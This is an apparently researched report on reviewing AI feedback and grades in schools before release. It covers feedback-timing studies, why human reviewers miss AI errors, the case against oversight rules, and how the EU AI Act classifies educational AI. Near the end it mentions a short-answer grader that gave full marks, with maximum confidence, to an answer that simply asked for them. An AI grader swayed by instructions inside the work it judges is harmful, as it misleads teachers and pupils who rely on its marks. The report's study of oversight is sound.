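The best evidence on ordinary coursework comes from *ManyClasses 1*, which ran the same randomised comparison in 38 college classes. The study included more than 2,081 students at five American universities, according to Campus Technology's *Indiana U Researchers Create New Model for Studying Student Learning at Scale* (2021). Students received feedback on assignments either immediately or a few days later, and the researchers compared their results on later class assessments. The estimated effect of timing was close to zero (0.002, with a 95% interval from −0.05 to 0.05). None of the 40 class and student characteristics that the researchers chose in advance clearly changed the result, though there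 were hints that delay might help a little in some undersampled kinds of class.

Because *ManyClasses 1* covers many subjects and instructors, it should count for more than the engineering course when a school decides whether a teacher can take two days to comment on homework. It doesn't settle the question for thirteen-year-olds, who may be less willing than college students to return to old work. It also provides almost no information about hints, because in both studies even the "immediate" group received feedback only after handing in their work.

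### Pupils and tasks that differ

Waiting for feedback can also harm some pupils more than average effects suggest. Shute cites research suggesting that low achievers may benefit from immediate feedback and high achievers from delay, and warns that delay may frustrate struggling or less motivated learners. A platform might sensibly have a tutor check AI feedback to its weakest pupils, since they are least able to spot a bad hint. But if this research is right, the pupils who then wait longest are also those most harmed by waiting.

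Research on task difficulty is less helpful because the findings conflict. According to Shute, Clariana concluded in 1999 that immediate feedback suits difficult tasks and delayed feedback may suit easy ones. But a 2000 study by Clariana, Wagner and Roher Murphy found that delay helped most on difficult questions and made almost no difference on easy ones. The findings may differ partly because being unable to finish a problem is a different kind of difficulty from being unsure of an answer already given.

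The subject being taught also makes some difference to when feedback works best. *Optimal timing of treatment for errors in second language learning* reviewed studies of correction and found that immediate feedback worked at least as well as delayed feedback. *Teacher Feedback to Improve Pupil Learning*, guidance for schools from the EEF, an English charity, recommends that teachers consider the task, the pupil and the class rather than follow a single rule. That advice suits a teacher with thirty pupils, but a platform's developers have to write some rule into its software.

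### Speed, content and amount

The content of feedback seems to matter much more than its timing. Wisniewski, Zierer and Hattie's meta-analysis, *The Power of Feedback Revisited* (2020), combined 994 results from 435 studies and found that feedback raised results by an average of 0.48 standard deviations (d = 0.48). With an effect of that size, the average pupil with feedback would score higher than about 68% of pupils without it. Rewards and punishments, which tell a pupil very little, had an effect of 0.24. Corrective feedback, which typically tells pupils whether an answer was right and what the right answer was, had an effect of 0.46. Feedback that also dealt with how the pupil was working had an effect of 0.99.

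These averages call for some caution. The 0.99 figure rests on only 42 results, and 17% of all results were negative before the researchers removed outliers. Journal studies also found larger effects than dissertations (0.49 against 0.36), which suggests that disappointing results often went unpublished. Even so, the gap between types of feedback is large. The meta-analysis did not test timing, but it notes that Hattie and Timperley, whose 2007 review made the subject popular, had found inconsistent results on timing.

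A school could argue for reviewing AI feedback before release because a teacher might turn "wrong, try again" into an explanation worth waiting for. That argument depends on whether teachers improve the drafts they see. AI can also help human evaluators give better feedback. *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which 354 undergraduates received feedback from human evaluators, some of whom had AI suggestions. Students revised better when their evaluators had the suggestions. This is evidence that AI can improve the content of feedback, not that students benefit from receiving it sooner.

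The amount of feedback matters separately from its timing. A teacher with thirty essays may manage one set of comments per pupil, while an AI can respond to five drafts from each. If pupils then improve, the extra responses may be the cause. *A meta-analysis of the effects of context, content, and task factors*, by Brummer, de Boer and colleagues, found an average effect of 0.41 across 116 trials of digitally delivered feedback, close to the figure for feedback in general.

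This changes how a school should estimate what pupils lose through prior review. If a tutor approves the comment the next day, the pupil loses only the benefit of speed, which may be nothing for homework. But if a platform has too few tutors and most comments never go out, the pupil loses the feedback itself, whatever the platform's rule on review, and the loss is closer to 0.4 than to zero.

### AI feedback compared with the alternatives

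Recent trials of AI feedback mostly compare it with no feedback or with feedback from a different source. *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (2026) summarises a trial by Meyer and colleagues in which some students revised their essays with comments from an early OpenAI model, while others received only a general instruction to revise. The comments improved the revisions slightly (d = 0.19), but students' ratings of how useful the help was differed far more (d = 1.19). This result and the engineering students' dislike of the delay that helped them suggest that asking pupils how much they value a quick response is a poor way to estimate v.

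*Generative AI offers more, but students revise less* (2026) randomly assigned 70 graduate students to feedback from a teacher or from an AI given one of two kinds of prompt. Assessors rated the best AI feedback above the teacher's, but the students' essays improved by similar amounts. With about 23 students in each group, the trial could easily have missed a modest difference. It does suggest that the benefit of feedback is limited by what students do with it, and a student who ignores a comment gains nothing from getting it early.

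Ates (2026), in *Human-centered GenAI feedback design in higher education*, looked at whether the gains lasted. The experiment covered 1,176 first-year science students in 48 course sections at four universities. Over several weeks, students wrote three short scientific arguments, received feedback and revised them. One group of sections used feedback from fellow students, and a second used immediate feedback from an AI system. In a third group, students had to evaluate their own draft before seeing the AI's comments. A fourth combined self-evaluation, fellow students' comments and AI feedback.

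Students who received immediate AI feedback improved their drafts more than those who received only peer comments (d = 0.25). This advantage was gone in week ten, when everyone wrote about a new topic without AI. The immediate-feedback group averaged 11.46 on a scale from 4 to 16, and students who had never had AI feedback averaged 11.82, a difference that could be due to chance. Students who had evaluated their own work before seeing the AI's comments averaged 12.61, clearly better than those who had gone straight to the comments (d = 0.39).

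Self-evaluation added work as well as a pause, so Ates's result doesn't show that waiting caused the improvement. But if pupils spend twenty minutes judging their own essay before they see a score, a teacher can check the score in that time, so the review adds no delay.

Benefits can also fade because people stop using the system. ASCD's *How effective is AI in giving writing feedback* describes a study in which users of an older automated writing tool gained 9.14 points on a 900-point state assessment in the first year, 4.38 in the second and 1.37 in the third. The researchers suspected that students had used it less as they moved to high school. *LLM-Generated Feedback Supports Learning If Learners Choose to Use It* (2025), a study of trainee tutors, makes a similar point in its title, though people who choose to read feedback might have learned more anyway.

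These trials show that AI feedback can help people revise. None of them gave learners the same AI comment at different times, so they show much less about what a learner would lose if a teacher approved the comment first.

### Which outputs can wait

Hints given during a problem lose the most value when delayed. The evidence for this is indirect, resting on Corbett and Anderson's time savings and the fact that a pupil who can't continue is idle. A minute is a defensible guess for v when a tutor answers promptly. Schroth's result gives reason to doubt this guess for right-or-wrong feedback, because a few seconds of thought before the verdict may be useful. Software can provide that pause without a tutor, so the pause's possible benefit is hardly an argument for prior review.

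Comments on a finished essay lose little value over a few days, provided the pupil reads them and still has a chance to revise. Ates's students had 48 hours to review their feedback and another 72 to submit the revision, so an overnight check would fit that schedule. The earlier calculation for practice essay scores assumed that waiting wasted five minutes. If it wastes none, prior review becomes worthwhile when a wrong score does 185 minutes of harm instead of 278. That threshold is still well above the half-hour of misdirected revision in the example, because the teacher still spends ten minutes reading.

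An end-of-unit report can wait until the teacher plans the next unit, but then it abruptly becomes much less useful. Pupils learn almost nothing from a final examination grade that they could use in a later attempt, so v is close to zero until results day. After that, a pupil could lose a college place because of a delay, which is serious but unrelated to learning.

### What the organisation learns

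Releasing an output can also benefit the organisation. If pupils who saw a hint usually get the next question right, the organisation has some reason to keep the hint, and next year's pupils may benefit. This benefit doesn't belong in v, which includes only what the current pupil loses by waiting.

Logs of students' submissions are also hard to interpret. *It's Complicated* (2026) studied three versions of an AI feedback system in a live programming course. In several comparisons, feedback was associated with more correct next submissions and fewer attempts before success. In the pooled data, it was associated with fewer correct next submissions, more remaining attempts and longer gaps before resubmission. Students who used the feedback also differed from those who never did, even on work they had begun before seeing any. A company with only such logs couldn't tell whether its hints had failed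 or had gone to students who were already stuck. The paper calls for random assignment and direct measures of learning, since a correct next answer may show only that the hint gave the answer away.

When tutors review hints before pupils see them, the platform loses little information about how pupils respond. It can observe a pupil's next attempt just as well after an approved hint as after an unreviewed one. It can't observe how pupils would have responded to the hints that tutors stopped, but a competent tutor expected those hints to mislead them. Each correction a tutor makes is also direct evidence of the AI's error rate, which can only be estimated roughly from pupils' later answers.

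Adding the value of information to the formula would also be dangerous. An organisation has most to learn when it knows least about how often its system is wrong, so the extra term would favour immediate release most strongly for new and untested systems, and pupils would bear the risk.

Experiments on learners can still be fair. *ManyClasses 1* compared two ordinary ways of returning homework, and teachers had no good reason to think either was harmful. In Ates's experiment, ethics boards approved the plan, and students could keep their work out of the research without affecting their grades. But students who refused still did the same class activities, so consent covered only the use of their data, not the feedback they received. A thirteen-year-old whose school sets homework on a platform has no more choice than those students did. A school that tries a new kind of hint on two classes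 should therefore expect those classes to benefit from it, even if nobody analyses the results.

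## How well people catch AI errors before release

The calculations for the hint and the examination grade used invented catch rates, assuming that a tutor catches 80% of wrong outputs and an examiner 60%. A school that writes "a teacher must approve every grade" seldom states a catch rate, but it still expects the teacher to notice a wrong grade. Rigissa Megalokonomou, an economist quoted in Monash University's *AI blind spot* (2026), says that whether human oversight works "tends to get assumed instead of being tested".

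### Why reviewers miss errors

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough checking. A teacher who believes the software marks well has a reason to read its feedback quickly, which makes her less likely to notice errors that would change her mind.

Careful readers are also prone to anchoring, the tendency to make estimates close to a number they have already seen. Suppose a teacher would have given an essay 14 out of 20 without seeing the AI's mark. If she sees the AI's 11 first, she may notice a weak conclusion that would justify it and settle on 12, so her check is no longer independent of the AI's mark.

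Reviewers' attention also fades when errors are rare. Suppose one item in 500 is wrong and a reviewer handles 100 an hour. She will see an error about once every five hours, and more than a third of her five-hour shifts will contain none. Even if she catches 80% of the errors, she will correct only one item in 625. Her employer can't easily tell how well she is doing, because nobody knows how many errors she has missed.

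People reading X-rays and screening airport baggage miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, analysed an experiment in which students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and non-cancerous. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, the students missed 51.1% of them on average. Majority votes of seven students missed even more. If each person is wrong more than half the time, and for the same reason, a majority will be wrong even more often. A second reviewer therefore adds little if both reviewers tend to overlook the same errors.

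That experiment involved no AI, and recognising a cell is unlike judging an essay, so the 51.1% figure can't be used to estimate what teachers would miss. But if the effect carries over, the formula is wrong to treat the catch rate as fixed. With the newer model, which gets 1% of examination grades wrong instead of 5%, examiners would rarely find an error and might catch 30% of them instead of 60%. Even if they never changed a correct grade to a wrong one, review would then save 10.5 minutes per grade instead of 105, barely more than the ten minutes it takes.

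People may also make less effort when they know the AI is good. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* tested this on 181 professional recruiters, who each reviewed 44 résumés. Some had an AI that was right about 99%, 85% or 75% of the time, and others had none. According to the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, recruiters with a lower-quality AI were less likely to select its recommended candidate automatically. A school that measures the share of errors its teachers catch with one model therefore can't assume the rate will hold for the next.

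The pay needed to keep reviewers attentive also rises sharply as errors become rarer, according to work by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon summarised in Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*. As an invented example, suppose a platform pays reviewers only for the errors they find and wants them to earn £20 an hour. Even if they catch every error, reviewers who check 100 items an hour would need £100 per error when one item in 500 contains an error, and £1,000 when one in 5,000 does.

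### Teachers who saw the AI's mark first

*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) tested 1,339 Greek teachers on deliberately wrong marks. Each teacher read a pupil's exercise with a proposed mark of 5 out of 10, which the researchers attributed either to a colleague or to an AI. The work deserved 8 in one version and 2 in the other. A list showed which of the pupil's five answers were correct, so finding the right mark required little more than counting them.

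Teachers who saw the unfairly low AI mark gave marks that were still about 1.6 points from the right one on average, so they removed only about half of the three-point error. When the same mark was attributed to a colleague, the average distance was 1.4 points. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, the researchers estimated that the AI label added 0.3 points to the distance, or 22% of the distance under the human label. For unfairly high marks, the distances were 1.8 points with the AI label and 1.9 with the human one, a difference that could be due to chance.

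The AI label made teachers slightly worse at correcting harsh marks, but most of the error they left in place had little to do with AI. Anchoring on the 5 they were shown is a likely reason, but the experiment can't show how large that effect was, because every teacher saw a 5 before marking and some might have given odd marks anyway. The AI label had its clearest effect on teachers who were under 51, had higher degrees or felt confident with technology, though the differences between groups were uncertain. A school that picks its keenest AI users as reviewers may therefore catch fewer errors.

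Unlike this exercise, real marking comes with no list of correct answers, which probably makes errors harder to catch. It also has consequences for a pupil, which this exercise did not, and these could make teachers more careful.

Dong, Lin and Lee (2026), in *EduPanel*, came closer to measuring a catch rate. Twelve people with teaching experience rated 12 teaching videos on ten qualities, from 1 to 5. They first rated everything without help, then saw an AI's scores and reasons and could revise their own. The researchers had changed some of the AI's scores by at least two points, and 26 of these planted errors were clear enough to use in the analysis. The instructions warned that the assistant could be wrong but did not mention the planted errors.

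The raters objected to 44% of the planted scores, catching 29% of two-point errors and 55% of four-point errors. They also objected to 10% of the correct scores. However, they rarely changed their own ratings, and only 17% of the revisions they made after seeing a planted score moved towards it. Committing to a rating first may have protected them from being swayed, but the experiment had no group that saw the AI's scores first.

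An examiner's objection should not lead straight to a new grade. If examiners had the same two rates with the 10,000 examination grades from the earlier example, 500 of them wrong, they would object to 220 of the wrong grades and 950 of the correct ones. Changing every grade they doubted would create far more errors than it removed. A doubtful grade should instead go to a second examiner, preferably one who hasn't seen either opinion.

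In ordinary use, teachers edit few of the comments that AI drafts for them. *Understanding Teacher Revisions of Large Language Model-Generated Feedback* (Borchers, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,349 AI-drafted comments from 117 teachers on Tutoria, a feedback platform used in Brazil. The teachers sent 77.8% of the drafts unchanged. About half of the teachers never edited a draft, while a tenth changed roughly two-thirds of their drafts or more. Nobody counted the errors in these drafts, so the unchanged ones may have been good. The tutors in the Eedi trial also sent most drafts with little or no editing.

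Teachers cut the drafts they changed from 48 words to 41 on average, and often turned explanations into brief corrections. In the meta-analysis by Wisniewski, Zierer and Hattie, feedback with more explanation had about twice the effect of simple correction. Although a shorter comment may be easier for a pupil to use, some of these teachers may therefore have made adequate feedback worse, which the formula counts as a harm of review.

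### When people and AI do worse together

The broadest evidence comes from *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together. The paper reports the differences as Hedges' g, which, like d, is in standard deviations.

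| Comparison | Average effect (g) |
|---|---|
| People with AI, against people alone | +0.64 |
| People with AI, against the better of the two alone | −0.23 |
| The same, where people alone beat the AI | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI alone beat people | −0.54 |
| The same, in tasks of choosing between options | −0.27 |
| The same, in tasks of creating something | +0.19 |

AI thus helped people, but an organisation would have done better still by using either people or the AI alone, whichever was more accurate. Vaccaro and colleagues describe a set of experiments that shows how this can happen. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and people with the AI 69%. In identifying birds, the AI alone was again right 73% of the time, but people alone were right 81% of the time and people with the AI 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people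 who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to overrule the AI.

This finding is directly relevant to review before release because, in over 95% of the systems studied, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. If a school's grading system is more accurate than its teachers, the −0.54 result suggests that their corrections could lower average accuracy. Review might still be worthwhile if it stops a few disastrous errors, such as a zero for a script that the software failed to read, because average accuracy doesn't give these errors extra weight.

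Whether a teacher is approving or writing may also matter. Approving a grade is a choice between options, whereas improving a draft comment is closer to creating something. The average gain for creative tasks was based on only 34 results and could be due to chance, but the difference between creative tasks and tasks that involved choosing was statistically significant. Explanations and confidence scores from the AI made no clear difference to how well people and AI performed together.

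These averages can't predict the result in any one school. The effects varied widely between experiments, the participants ranged from doctors to online workers, and the AI systems predate today's models. Newer systems are more often better than the person checking them, and people and AI together did worst in that situation.

People can also trust AI too little. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average because the radiologists gave them too little weight. The radiologists also treated the AI's prediction and their own reading as independent evidence, although both may rest on the same X-ray. Giving radiologists information that the AI lacked did improve their performance. In an earlier version of the work, with 227 radiologists, Agarwal, Moehring and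 colleagues (2023) concluded that unless these mistakes can be corrected, most cases should go to a person alone or to the AI alone, rather than to a person assisted by AI.

When reviewing AI feedback, teachers can draw on information that a reviewer who sees only the text on the screen lacks. For example, a teacher may know that a pupil missed three weeks through illness, or that the class learned a different method from the one in the AI's hint.

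### Green's case against oversight rules

Ben Green, who studies algorithmic fairness at the University of Michigan, argues that requiring human review can do harm when reviewers often miss errors. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), he examined 41 policies and found that they relied on oversight that the evidence suggests people can't reliably provide. Because the requirement still reassures the public, an agency can adopt a faulty or contested algorithm that it would otherwise struggle to defend, and both the agency and the software company can avoid responsibility for its mistakes.

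In a hypothetical case, an examination board buys an essay-grading system with a poor record on pupils who write in a second language. When critics object, the board replies that an examiner approves every grade. But each examiner has two minutes per script and misses most of the errors. When a pupil loses a college place because of a wrong grade, the board blames the examiner who approved it, and nobody asks why the board bought the system.

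Green would require an agency to show that using the algorithm is appropriate at all, and to give evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public would then review the agency's case before the agency could use the algorithm.

One reply is that imperfect review can still prevent a lot of harm. In the invented examination example, review is worthwhile unless the catch rate falls below 6%, so 44% would be ample, provided examiners don't change correct grades to wrong ones. Abolishing review would leave pupils with the same faulty system and no examiner to catch its errors. But this reply covers only the balance of harm once a system is in use, and doesn't answer Green's complaint that the promise of review helped to get the system adopted.

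Others accept much of the criticism but try to improve the rule. Li and colleagues argue that even if software takes over routine checking, people must still authorise and revise the standards it applies. They also say that whoever signs off needs the evidence, time and power to act. Writing for IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, Orrie Dinstein and Jaymin Kim agree that a badly designed check can create a false sense of security. They would reserve human review for consequential decisions, choose reviewers who have the knowledge each check requires, and leave minor outputs to periodic oversight.

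Green's argument seems strongest where an institution offers review as its reason for trusting a system, and weaker where it already has some reason to trust the system and review is an extra precaution. A school can tell which case applies by asking whether it would still use the software if reviewers caught only a third of its errors. If it wouldn't, it shouldn't rely on the reviewers until it has measured how many errors they catch.

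### What effective prior review requires

Schools are tempted to cut review time first. Jisc's *The Practicalities of Keeping the Human in the Loop* (2026) reports early findings from a British pilot in which colleges and universities used AI for marking and feedback. It warns that a reviewer may end up scanning the work and the AI's comments before clicking "next". One reason is that institutions joined the pilot to reduce workload, and a lecturer who reads every script thoroughly may save no time. Tom Moule, who works on the pilot, told Times Higher Education (*Retaining human oversight of AI marking ‘complex’, trial finds*, 2026) that the benefit might be richer feedback for the same effort, but a school that has already budgeted for the saved hours can't choose that option.

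Reviewers also need to know the subject. One video in Dong and colleagues' experiment placed the copying of DNA in the wrong phase of cell division. All 12 raters accepted the explanation as essentially correct, and one commented that they lacked the knowledge to judge it. The AI flagged the mistake. A biology teacher might have caught it too, whereas adding more raters similar to these 12 would probably not have helped.

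Reviewers need to be able to reject an AI grade in practice, not only on paper. If approving a grade takes one click and changing it takes a form and a meeting, examiners will approve grades they doubt. Their sense of who is responsible may also matter. In the Greek experiment, when the AI gave a harsh mark, teachers who saw it as more responsible for that mark tended to choose a final mark further from the correct one. Goulas and colleagues asked about responsibility only after the teachers had marked the work, so the result suggests a cause but doesn't prove it. Still, it supports telling reviewers plainly that the decision is theirs.

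Reviewers need to see the evidence required to judge an output. For a hint, this is the question, the pupil's working and the earlier messages; for an essay grade, it is the essay and the mark scheme. A clearer layout isn't enough by itself. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) found that people checking AI agents' work missed small but important errors in a long record of the agent's steps. A redesigned display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy. A school testing a new review screen should therefore count the errors its teachers catch, because asking whether they like the screen could be misleading.

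The best protection against anchoring is to have reviewers judge the work before they see the AI's assessment. In what Jisc calls dual marking, the educator reads the work and makes notes before opening the AI's feedback, then uses both to produce a second draft. New Zealand goes further with some machine-scored writing, which human markers re-mark without seeing the machine's score. Jisc reports that dual marking is successful but gives no measurement of errors caught, so the case for it rests mainly on what is known about anchoring.

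Judging an essay before seeing the AI's feedback adds little work, because the teacher has to read the essay anyway. This makes less sense for a hint, since a tutor who has worked out what to tell the pupil could just send that. Tutoria uses a lighter version, in which teachers mark an answer as correct, partly correct or incorrect before the AI drafts its comment, so they at least judge independently whether the answer is right.

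Reviewers can also practise on known errors. Epping and colleagues ran a field experiment on a platform where people label medical images for pay or prizes and receive feedback on test images mixed in with the real ones. Cancerous cells made up 20% of the real images. When the researchers raised the share of cancerous cells in the test images from 20% to 50%, people missed fewer of them in the real images, even though they couldn't tell which images were real. A tutoring company could similarly mix deliberately bad hints into its reviewers' queue, as long as its software stops those hints from reaching pupils. This would also let the company measure its reviewers' catch rate for use in the formula.

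### Reviewing fewer items

If attention fades when errors are rare, a platform can send reviewers fewer items with a higher share of errors. In the earlier example, a perfect filter put all 200 bad hints into a group of 2,000. A reviewer checking 100 hints an hour would see ten errors an hour instead of one every five hours. For hints, the delay still outweighed the benefit, but filtering could suit practice scores or examination grades, where each review takes longer and a wrong result can matter more.

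Software can find some of the doubtful items. *CHiLLER* (Raikote, Randl and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that marks short answers in a university data-mining course and estimates its confidence in each mark. In a test on 180 answers that a teacher had already marked, the AI's mark was wrong by two or more points on 12. The system sent its 29 least certain marks to the teacher, and these included 9 of the 12 large errors. Almost a third of the marks sent to the teacher were therefore badly wrong, compared with 2% of those released.

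Reviewing only the 29 answers would take about a sixth of the reading, but the teacher would catch more errors only if the catch rate rose enough. If the teacher read all 180 answers and noticed 44% of the large errors, as the raters did with planted errors in *EduPanel*, they would correct about five. At the same rate, they would correct four by reading only the 29. They would need to notice 59% of the large errors in those 29 to match the full review.

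That improvement is plausible, and the experiments on rare targets support it. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, for instance, describes an experiment in which people missed fewer targets as targets became more common. However, these experiments used image searches, and Raikote and colleagues replayed old marks without testing whether a teacher would correct the AI's. There is no experiment that gives comparable teachers the same AI marks at different error rates and counts the errors they catch. Doubtful answers may also be hard for people to judge, which would offset some of the gain. Alex Moehring, one of the radiology researchers, suggests in the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better* that automating confident decisions and giving people the harder ones may produce better results than involving them in everything. That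 approach is reasonable for marking too, but unproven.

How well people catch errors also depends on whether the AI's confidence scores are reliable. When Raikote and colleagues set the scores using earlier years of the course, the system was overconfident on the new examination, so they had to reset them using teacher-marked answers from that examination. In another test, a version with too little training on the course gave full marks, with maximum confidence, to an answer that simply asked for them. A teacher who reviewed only low-confidence answers would not have seen it.

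## Where laws and AI companies' policies draw the line in education

When a school sets its tiers, it has to consider legal and contractual limits as well as estimates of harm and delay. The European Union's AI Act, data protection law and AI companies' terms all restrict what a school or tutoring platform may do with an AI's output. All of them set stricter limits on final examination grades than on maths hints. They differ on the outputs in between, and only some require a person to review an individual output before it takes effect.

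### The AI Act's list of educational uses

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, regulates AI systems according to their purpose. Most of its duties fall on the provider, usually the company that develops and sells a system. Some fall on the deployer, such as a school that uses it. Annex III of the Act lists uses that make a system "high-risk", and point 3 of the annex names four in education:

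- deciding whom a school, university or course admits, or assigning people to one
- evaluating learning outcomes
- assessing which level of education someone should receive or can access
- monitoring students for prohibited behaviour during tests

High-risk systems are legal, but they must meet requirements on testing, record-keeping, accuracy and human oversight. *AI Act*, the European Commission's overview of the law, gives exam scoring as its example from education, which can affect the course of someone's professional life. The Act bans some other systems, including those that infer pupils' emotions for anything other than medical or safety reasons. A school can't make a banned system lawful by having a teacher approve its outputs.

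Of the four uses, evaluating learning outcomes matters most for the tutoring platform. Taken literally, the phrase could cover nearly everything the platform does. The AI has to evaluate a pupil's answer to write a hint about 1/2 + 1/3, and a practice essay score is itself an evaluation. The Act's full wording includes outcomes "used to steer the learning process", which sounds much like what an adaptive tutor does.

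### Feedback that supports learning and marks that count

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) defines the evaluation of learning outcomes more narrowly. A system qualifies only if it contributes, through summative assessment, to "a final decision affecting educational and professional pathways". Summative assessment includes final grades and any intermediate grades that count towards them. Tutoring systems that give personalised feedback, and software that adjusts the difficulty of exercises to a pupil's performance, are generally not classed as high-risk.

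Two of the Commission's examples fall outside it. One is a language-learning app that students choose to use and that corrects their errors instantly, as long as it doesn't lead to a recognised credential. The other is a tool that comments on students' pronunciation to help them improve, where teachers don't use the comments for grades that count. If a teacher started adding the tool's fluency scores to an oral grade, the reason for excluding the tool would no longer apply.

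Two other examples are high-risk. One is a grading system that analyses tests, quizzes or exams that count towards a final evaluation and proposes grades. It is high-risk even though a teacher may reject its proposals. The other is a learning assistant that writes a report on each student at the end of a unit, with grades, strengths, weaknesses and recommendations. The Commission accepts that these reports help students improve, but it classes the assistant as high-risk because the teacher also uses the reports to decide grades at the end of the academic period.

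The learning assistant is almost identical to the invented platform's end-of-unit report. The system is probably not high-risk if the teacher uses the report only to plan lessons, but it is high-risk if the same report helps the teacher settle a grade. The draft sets no minimum weight for the assessment, so an AI that marks a quiz worth 2% of the final grade is in the same class as one that marks the final examination.

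An AI system can also be high-risk even if its scores never count towards a grade. The European Commission includes systems that assign students to courses within a school or assess whether they should move to a higher-level course. A system that scores practice work would therefore be high-risk if it was intended to help a head of department choose students for the advanced class. The Commission reasons that a misplaced student may lose opportunities for a long time, even though teachers can override the AI's recommendation.

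Purpose here means the purpose the provider intends. Under Article 25 of the Act, an organisation that changes a system's purpose in a way that makes it high-risk takes on the duties of a provider. If the company sells its scorer for practice only, and the head of department uses old practice scores for placement anyway, the school could take on those duties.

A company can't avoid the high-risk class by splitting its product either. If the practice scorer passes its results to the report writer, and the reports materially influence a pupil's grade, the European Commission treats the two as a single high-risk system.

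The draft leaves some cases unclear. The Commission says that evaluations may be used to recommend remedial modules or steer later teaching automatically, yet it excludes adaptive learning systems because they support learning. A platform that gives a struggling pupil easier fractions for ten minutes is clearly harmless adaptation, but one that quietly keeps her on an easier track for a year affects her education much as a placement decision would. The draft doesn't specify how long or how firm the steering must be before the exclusion no longer applies.

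### Draft guidelines and a delayed law

The European Commission published the guidelines on 19 May 2026 and still labels them a draft. The consultation was due to close on 23 June, according to William Fry's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*. The Commission does not appear to have adopted a final version by early December. Even a final version would not bind the courts. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively, though it expects national regulators to follow the Commission's approach. A court that gave more weight to the Act's wording on steering the learning process could bring some tutoring systems back into the high-risk class.

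The rules for high-risk systems in education do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the date to 2 December 2027. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note updated in October 2026, confirms the new date. The rules were delayed partly because the European standards bodies had twice missed deadlines for the technical standards companies would use to show compliance.

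Some systems will have even longer to comply. If a company puts an essay grader into use before December 2027, the high-risk rules won't apply to it until the company significantly changes its design. Systems intended for public authorities, which may include some state schools, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

### Exemptions and profiling

According to the European Commission, a company can't avoid the high-risk class by requiring a teacher to approve every grade, because the class depends on what the system is for.

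The Act does exempt some systems used for the purposes in Annex III. Article 6(3) sets out four kinds of exempt task, and the Commission gives examples from education for each:

- **A narrow procedural task.** A calculator works out a student's average from existing grades and the weight of each assessment.
- **Improving work a person has finished.** A checker looks for ambiguous wording in an exam paper that a teacher has written.
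- **Detecting patterns in past decisions.** A tool flags a teacher who has always marked an assignment generously and suddenly gives some students low marks for similar work. A person then investigates.
- **Preparing for an assessment.** A tool suggests questions that a teacher could ask to find out whether a student is ready for a course.

The AI does not judge a student's work in any of these examples. The Commission interprets the exemptions narrowly. It treats a system that gives a score as doing more than a narrow procedural task, and one that recommends a specific result as doing more than preparation. The most common arrangement in AI marking, where the AI suggests a mark and the teacher decides, is therefore high-risk whenever the mark counts.

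Having the teacher mark the essay first, as in the dual marking that Jisc describes, and the AI check the result afterwards helps only a little. If the AI points out that the teacher added up the marks wrongly, the company could argue that the AI is improving finished work. If the AI proposes 14 where the teacher gave 11, the exemption probably doesn't apply, because the Commission doesn't allow the AI to offer a materially different result. The more informative check is therefore regulated more heavily, which makes some sense because it is also more likely to change the grade.

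Systems that profile people can't use any of the exemptions. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their performance, reliability or behaviour. The European Commission expects the educational systems in Annex III to do this often. But profiling alone doesn't make a system high-risk. A tutor that records which fractions a pupil finds hard may well be profiling, but the exclusion affects it only if its purpose is already listed in Annex III.

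The provider decides whether its own system qualifies for an exemption. The European Union regulation that delayed the rules still requires the provider to document this assessment and register the system in a public database, and national authorities can ask to see the assessment. A school considering a marking tool that its provider considers exempt could ask for the same document before buying.

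### What the AI Act requires of human overseers

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use, with measures that match each system's risks, autonomy and setting (reproduced in the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). A high-risk classification does not mean that a person must approve every output.

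The people overseeing the system must be able, as appropriate and proportionate, to:

- understand its capacities and limits and watch for faults
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- stop it safely

Article 14 goes further only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm each identification before anyone acts on it, with exceptions in areas such as law enforcement. Since lawmakers required a check on individual results only for biometric identification, it is hard to read the same requirement into the rules for examination grades.

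An examination board might therefore argue that it could release AI grades immediately, provided trained staff monitored the system and could reverse a wrong grade. A regulator might answer that when a grade decides a college place, the risk requires human review before release. Both arguments are consistent with the Act, and the draft guidelines don't resolve the disagreement. Article 26 separately requires the school or board to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, but it doesn't require them to review every grade.

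The Act would make the error rate p in the earlier formula easier to estimate. Providers must test a high-risk system against thresholds they set beforehand and state its accuracy in the instructions, including, where appropriate, its accuracy for particular groups of people. A school could use these figures to estimate p for its own pupils. However, Article 14 does not expressly require anyone to measure the catch rate.

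Awareness of automation bias is a weak substitute, because the raters in Dong and colleagues' experiment missed more than half of the planted errors even after a warning. An overseer could satisfy a checklist based on Article 14 and still miss most wrong grades, which is close to the false reassurance that Green criticises.

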